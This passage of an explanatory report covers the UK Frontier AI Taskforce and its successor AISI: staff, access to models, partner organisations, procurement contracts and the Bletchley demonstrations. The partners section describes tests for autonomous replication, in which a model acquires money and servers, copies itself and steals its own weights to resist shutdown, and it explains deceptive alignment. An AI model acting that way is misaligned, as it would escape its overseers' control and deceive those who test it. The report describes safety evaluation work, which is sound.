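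So 23 was almost certainly the full number of researchers, and the Taskforce probably had about two dozen at most when it ended. With 168 years of experience between them, 23 people would have averaged just over seven years each. A typical member would then have started in about 2016 or 2017, before OpenAI released its first GPT model in 2018, so much of the total experience must have been in machine learning generally.

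The May report gave the headcount but not the total years of experience. This was an improvement, since a headcount is easier to check and can be compared with the stated goal of 50 to 60.

### Computing power and access to models

Hogarth wanted researchers in government to have the same resources as those at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI. The Taskforce turned first to 10DS, the data science team in the Prime Minister's office, for computing power. It needed the computing power partly for fine-tuning (training a finished model a little further) and partly for interpretability research (trying to work out what happens inside a model).

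Larger experiments would have to wait for Isambard-AI, a supercomputer with thousands of specialised chips that the Taskforce had helped DSIT and the University of Bristol launch. In October 2023 Hogarth wrote that such investments "fundamentally change" the projects open to his researchers. But Bristol had not yet built the machine, and the Taskforce became AISI days later.

Access to the companies' models took longer to arrange than the first announcements implied. DailyAI's *UK Secures Access to Models from OpenAI, DeepMind, and Anthropic* (2023) quoted Sunak telling London Tech Week in June 2023 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give "early or priority access". Under that wording, a company could offer good access only after release. Morrison's *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week* nonetheless reported the promise as early access to new models.

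In September Hogarth wrote that the companies had "already committed" to deep access. By 30 October he was more careful, saying that the Taskforce had been working with them since June to secure it. Nine days later Clifford told MPs that the agreements with the three companies were still under negotiation and were very complex because of the commercial secrets and security involved.

Clifford also said that the government was not asking for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He believed testers should have a model in whatever form the public would get it. They would test only a chatbot if that was all the company offered, but would also test fine-tuning if customers could do it. This approach makes sense for finding out what a criminal could do with a product, but is less useful for interpretability, which generally requires the weights. To do that work, the researchers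 would have needed openly available models or a company's help, however much computing power they had.

At the Bletchley summit more companies agreed to testing before release, though again without legal obligation. AISI reported in February 2024 that such testing had begun. That month the companies were pressing AISI to work faster, according to a Financial Times report relayed by China Daily. They wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if it found a fault.

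Politico published a more damaging report that spring. According to a summary in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to share models with AISI before release, and only Google DeepMind had done so. AISI's report in May did little to contradict this. It mentioned pre-deployment tests on one unnamed frontier model and "real engagement" from the leading companies.

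Access then improved. By November 2024 AISI had tested 16 models (Hersey, 2024, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*), though some were presumably already on the market. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had held back from the public because of its hacking abilities. The New York Times reported that AISI's researchers still do not receive information about how the companies train their leading models.

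In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected partners without first giving it to AISI. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* said British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described a fear that only Washington would review frontier models. The Financial Times said this was the first time a company had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. This seems to conflict with Politico's account of Anthropic's 2024 release of Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public.

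The government pointed out that AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so a single refusal may not amount to a policy. But Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. He has the stronger case on the law, since AISI still cannot compel a company to hand over a model.

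## The partner organisations

The Taskforce had at most about two dozen researchers, too few to study every danger on its list, so it also relied on outside organisations. Hogarth introduced four of them in its September report: ARC Evals, Trail of Bits, the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for AI Safety. He added that the Taskforce would be "engaging" with Redwood Research and Jeff Alstott, Christopher Mouton and their team at RAND.

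In October the government announced contracts with Advai, Faculty and Gryphon Scientific, in an update reproduced in North East Technology Park's *Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks* (2023). Apollo Research and OpenMined completed the list on 30 October. By then the Frontier AI Taskforce also counted Redwood and RAND as partners, bringing the total to eleven, but it did not explain what had changed since September.

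| Partner | Announced (2023) | Kind of body | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals | 7 September | Non-profit that tests AI models | Assess risks "just beyond the frontier" before the summit |
| Redwood Research | 7 September, as a group to engage | AI safety research group | Help with the same work as ARC Evals |
| RAND | 7 September, as a group to engage | Non-profit policy research organisation | Help with the same work as ARC Evals |
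| Trail of Bits | 7 September | Cybersecurity company | Study how frontier AI affects cyber risk |
| Collective Intelligence Project | 7 September | Non-profit working on the governance of technology | Develop social evaluations |
| Center for AI Safety | 7 September | AI safety non-profit | Connect the Taskforce with the wider scientific community |
| Advai | By 19 October | British AI testing company | Safety research, not described further |
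| Faculty | By 19 October | British AI company | Safety research, not described further |
| Gryphon Scientific | By 19 October | American biosecurity consultancy | Study language models in the life sciences |
| Apollo Research | 30 October | AI safety research organisation | Study loss of human control |
| OpenMined | 30 October | Non-profit that builds open-source software | Build shared infrastructure for safety research |

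The term "partner" loosely covered companies on paid contracts, two people on secondment and groups that the Taskforce only planned to talk to.

### What five of the partners worked on

ARC Evals had already tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their release, which the Taskforce was still negotiating to do. It had examined them for "autonomous replication and adaptation", the ability of a model connected to ordinary software tools to keep itself running without human help. The model would have to get money, rent computers, install copies of itself on them and find another way whenever a step failed. People would struggle to switch such a system off, because closing one account would leave the other copies running.

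A model that a company runs on its own servers would also have to steal its own weights first. Testers can still learn something by giving the model each step as a separate task and counting how many it completes.

The Taskforce wanted ARC Evals to look further ahead, at models that did not exist yet. Hogarth expected a few companies to finish training much stronger models in the first half of 2024. Anyone assessing those models in autumn 2023 had to extrapolate from weaker ones, and the discussion paper for the summit warned that abilities are hard to predict.

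For cyber attacks, a more familiar danger, the Taskforce went to Trail of Bits, a conventional security firm, where Heidy Khlaaf was to lead the work. She specialised in checking the software of safety-critical systems, where a fault can kill people, and had led OpenAI's safety evaluation of Codex, a model that writes computer code. Engineers in her field usually specify what a system must and must not do, then verify that it complies. That practice is hard to apply to a general-purpose chatbot because nobody can write a full specification for one.

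The Collective Intelligence Project lent the Taskforce its two co-founders, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, to develop social evaluations. The organisation tries out new ways of governing powerful technology for the collective good. Its recent work included a "constitution" for an AI system, a set of written principles for the model's behaviour that draws on the views of ordinary people. Social evaluations are hard to design because, while a tester can check whether a model gives working instructions for an attack, a biased answer may look harmless by itself and do damage only when an employer or a public service relies on thousands like it.

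Apollo Research worked on loss of human control, especially deceptive alignment. A model is deceptively aligned if it behaves as its developers want during training and testing only because this helps it pursue some other goal later. Ordinary tests are little use for detecting this, since the model would pass them. Apollo therefore studied both how language models behave and what happens inside them. Studying what happens inside a model generally requires its weights, which the government was not requesting from the companies. Hogarth wrote on 30 October that the Taskforce had "been working with" Apollo, so the work had begun before the announcement.

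OpenMined builds tools for managing access to data, computing power and models. The Taskforce wanted such tools so that governments and research organisations could work together on safety. The tools would have been useful in the talks with AI companies, where each side had secrets to keep from the other.

### The contracts

Public procurement records, mainly on two government websites, show what the Taskforce paid four of the partners, all companies. The earliest award, listed on one of these sites, Contracts Finder (2023), was £164,700 to Trail of Bits for four weeks from 24 July. When Hogarth wrote on 7 September that the Taskforce was "kicking off" its collaboration with the firm, the first contract had already ended and a second was under way.

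| Supplier | Contract period (2023) | Value | Procedure on record | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits | 24 July to 21 August | £164,700 | Call-off from a framework | Contracts Finder |
| Trail of Bits | 4 to 18 September | £88,000 | Call-off from a framework | Contracts Finder |
| Faculty | 5 September to 3 November | £487,325 | Direct award | Contracts Finder |
| Trail of Bits | 18 September to 30 October | £406,100 | Records conflict | Contracts Finder |
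| Gryphon Scientific | 21 September to 20 November | £52,776 | Direct award | Contracts Finder |
| Advai | 25 September to 20 November | £122,870 | Direct award | Contracts Finder |

The six contracts come to about £1.32 million, a little over 1 per cent of the Taskforce's initial £100 million. Trail of Bits received half of the contract total. Its fee rose from roughly £41,000 a week in the summer to £68,000 a week in the run-up to the summit.

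There is little sign of competition for the contracts. A direct award goes to a supplier without a competition. A framework is a list of approved suppliers, and a department may hold a small competition among them or buy directly from one. Contracts Finder lists the framework route for the largest Trail of Bits contract, but Find Tender's *Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security* (2023) records an award with no call for competition and a single tender. The stated reason is that only Trail of Bits could supply the services, "owing to technical reasons".

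Find Tender's *AI Safety Research Services* (2023) gives the same explanation for Faculty, in almost the same words, and refers to a "unique capability" without describing it. Both notices also have the box ticked for purchases outside the scope of the procurement regulations, but then cite one of those regulations to justify the award, which is probably a clerical error.

It is plausible that few firms could do this work in 2023, and the summit left no time for a long tender. But calling Faculty's capability "unique" among British AI consultancies is a strong claim, and rivals could not dispute it without a description of that capability. Hogarth had also invested in Faculty, though he had agreed to stay out of such decisions and later sold his stake.

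The smallest contract concerned biology, one of Hogarth's two leading examples of danger. According to its title in Consolidate's *Gryphon Scientific*, Gryphon was to find out how far large language models, the systems behind chatbots, could speed up progress in the life sciences. Knowing this also helps to judge how far a model could assist someone making a biological weapon. Gryphon also gave the Taskforce the biosecurity expertise that its advisory board lacked.

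No 2023 award notice has been found for ARC Evals, Redwood, the Collective Intelligence Project, Apollo or OpenMined. They may have worked unpaid, or under grants, secondments or small contracts for which no notice was published. It is also unclear whether RAND or the Center for AI Safety received money.

### The demonstrations at Bletchley

The Taskforce and its partners had their first chance to show results on 1 November, the opening day of the summit. According to the October report, the team would give ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Hogarth expected them to be the "most compelling and nuanced" presentations of frontier AI risk by any government so far. Advai's and Gryphon's contracts had nearly three weeks left, so anything they contributed was presumably provisional.

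Hogarth hoped the demonstrations would convince governments to act together before more capable systems arrived. A vivid demonstration can show in ten minutes that a model can do something harmful, but it doesn't measure the risk, which also depends on how often the model does so and whether a criminal would gain much from it.

The AI Safety Institute described methods for answering those questions in its approach to evaluations, published in February 2024. For misuse, it planned "human uplift" evaluations, which assess how much an AI system helps someone carry out a harmful task compared with existing tools such as internet search. If people do just as well with a search engine, the model adds little danger, even if its answers look alarming. For loss of control, the institute planned to test AI agents, which make longer-term plans and use tools such as web browsers with only partial supervision.

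The demonstrations seem to have had some effect. After the summit, ministers reported in a statement to the UK Parliament that attendees, informed by the demonstrations and the discussion paper, had found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability particularly pressing. Societal harm, the remaining subject, came up in discussions about disinformation and inequality but was not listed among these dangers. Ministers had an interest in reporting success, and they did not separate the effect of the demonstrations from that of the paper.

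techUK (2024) listed the institute's priorities for testing before release as misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards. The list no longer included unpredictable progress, one of the four original subjects, perhaps because it describes a trend across many models and nobody can test a single model for it. The demonstrations could use only models that existed in 2023, which are far weaker than today's.

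### The charge of a narrow circle

In Byline Times, The Citizens accused the Taskforce of drawing on people and groups close to effective altruism, and described the movement as centred on "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate the income. Earning to give is only one part of the movement. Effective altruists try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good they can, and many came to regard advanced AI as one of the greatest dangers to humanity. Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to the movement, paid for much of the early work on AI safety.

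Christiano, a co-founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), was the article's best example. He was advising the Taskforce, which had chosen ARC's testing team, ARC Evals, as a partner. The September report mentioned his role at ARC and, further down, the partnership with ARC Evals, but did not connect the two.

The article also traced Christiano's ties to Open Philanthropy. In 2017 the fund gave $30 million to OpenAI, where Christiano then worked. He was also advising the fund and shared a home with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, who by 2023 was advising ARC. *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), The Citizens' dossier behind the article, cites Open Philanthropy's own disclosure of relationships for that grant. The grant had nothing to do with the Taskforce. Karnofsky's role at ARC is more relevant, because it links Open Philanthropy to Christiano and ARC in the year the Taskforce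 chose them as adviser and partner.

The other example was Krueger who, according to Byline Times, had helped Mila, Bengio's institute, get a $2.4 million grant from Open Philanthropy and had "personally received" about $2.3 million from bodies tied to the movement. If the $2.3 million consisted of research grants, which is likely for an academic, most of it would have paid for students and computing rather than for Krueger himself.

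The list of partners also supports the charge. Four of the eleven (ARC Evals, Redwood, the Center for AI Safety and Apollo) were specialist AI safety groups, and the Taskforce had already hired people with experience at Redwood and the Center for AI Safety. RAND is much older and broader, but it had taken $25 million from Open Philanthropy, according to *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, a hostile Daily Beast article that relied on Politico's reporting.

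The other six partners fit the pattern much less well. Trail of Bits is a security company. According to the company's own announcement, *DSIT (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology) and the Frontier AI Taskforce* (Carruthers, 2023), Advai grew out of contracts with the Ministry of Defence. Gryphon advised on biology, Faculty sold AI services, and OpenMined built software for sharing access. The Collective Intelligence Project worked on social effects, as did Chowdhury, whom the Taskforce recruited in October 2023. All the money in the known 2023 contracts went to companies outside the AI safety circle.

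Money is a poor measure of influence, though. Hogarth described ARC Evals, Redwood and RAND as "driving forward" the work on risks beyond the frontier, and people from that circle probably did more than any contractor to decide which extreme risks the Taskforce took seriously. Others who had tested a model for autonomous replication would have been hard to find, so some overlap was unavoidable.

The article's second complaint was about closeness to the AI companies. Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, co-founders of DeepMind, had invested in Clifford's firm, Entrepreneur First, and Google had given Mila about $10 million since 2016. The Citizens linked the two complaints by arguing that talk of doom helps large companies distract from present harms and shut out competitors. But some people in the safety circle wanted much tougher limits on those companies than the companies themselves wanted.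 Krueger, for example, now campaigns to stop them from building some AI systems, which makes it odd to say that he serves their interests.

In its defence, the government relied on DSIT's normal conflict-of-interest rules, which may have worked well. But the department did not answer when The Citizens asked whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI. The Taskforce could have dealt with the most obvious conflict by stating that he took no part in decisions about ARC Evals, but it published no such statement.

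### After 2023

ARC Evals, the testing team that had worked with the Taskforce, separated from ARC at the end of 2023 and became METR, an independent non-profit. Christiano's return to ARC in 2026 therefore did not put him back in charge of that team.

All four contractors got more work when the Taskforce became AISI. Faculty received the most, £1,054,475 for three months from January 2024, according to Contracts Finder (2024). Its work included jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and spear-phishing (writing fraudulent messages aimed at a particular person). Gryphon's new contract was worth about £268,000 at first and £392,487 after an extension, according to Contracts Finder, more than seven times the value of its first contract. The Faculty and Gryphon contracts were both direct awards.

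Trail of Bits received another £255,600 without competition to test models' safeguards (BidStats, *AI Safety Guardrails Evaluation*, 2024). Those three awards alone were worth £1.7 million, more than all the known contracts of 2023 combined. Advai had a much smaller contract, worth £30,000 for a few weeks in December 2023. BidStats lists it under a cloud hosting framework.

Only two of the eleven have a documented contract with AISI running into 2025 or later. Faculty won a £298,630 contract to help AISI's safeguards team work out how attackers might defeat a model's protections, and Contracts Finder gives its end date as 31 March 2025. According to Stotles' *CNI Monitoring*, RAND's European arm has a £348,959 contract to develop ways of spotting risks as AI spreads through critical national infrastructure. The notice uses the name AI Security Institute, so it dates from February 2025 or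 later. The others, including METR and Apollo, may well cooperate with AISI without a contract, which procurement records would not show.

AISI was still buying outside help with testing in 2025. *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), a July award notice on Find Tender, describes a contract for work in much the same areas that Trail of Bits and ARC Evals had worked on in 2023.
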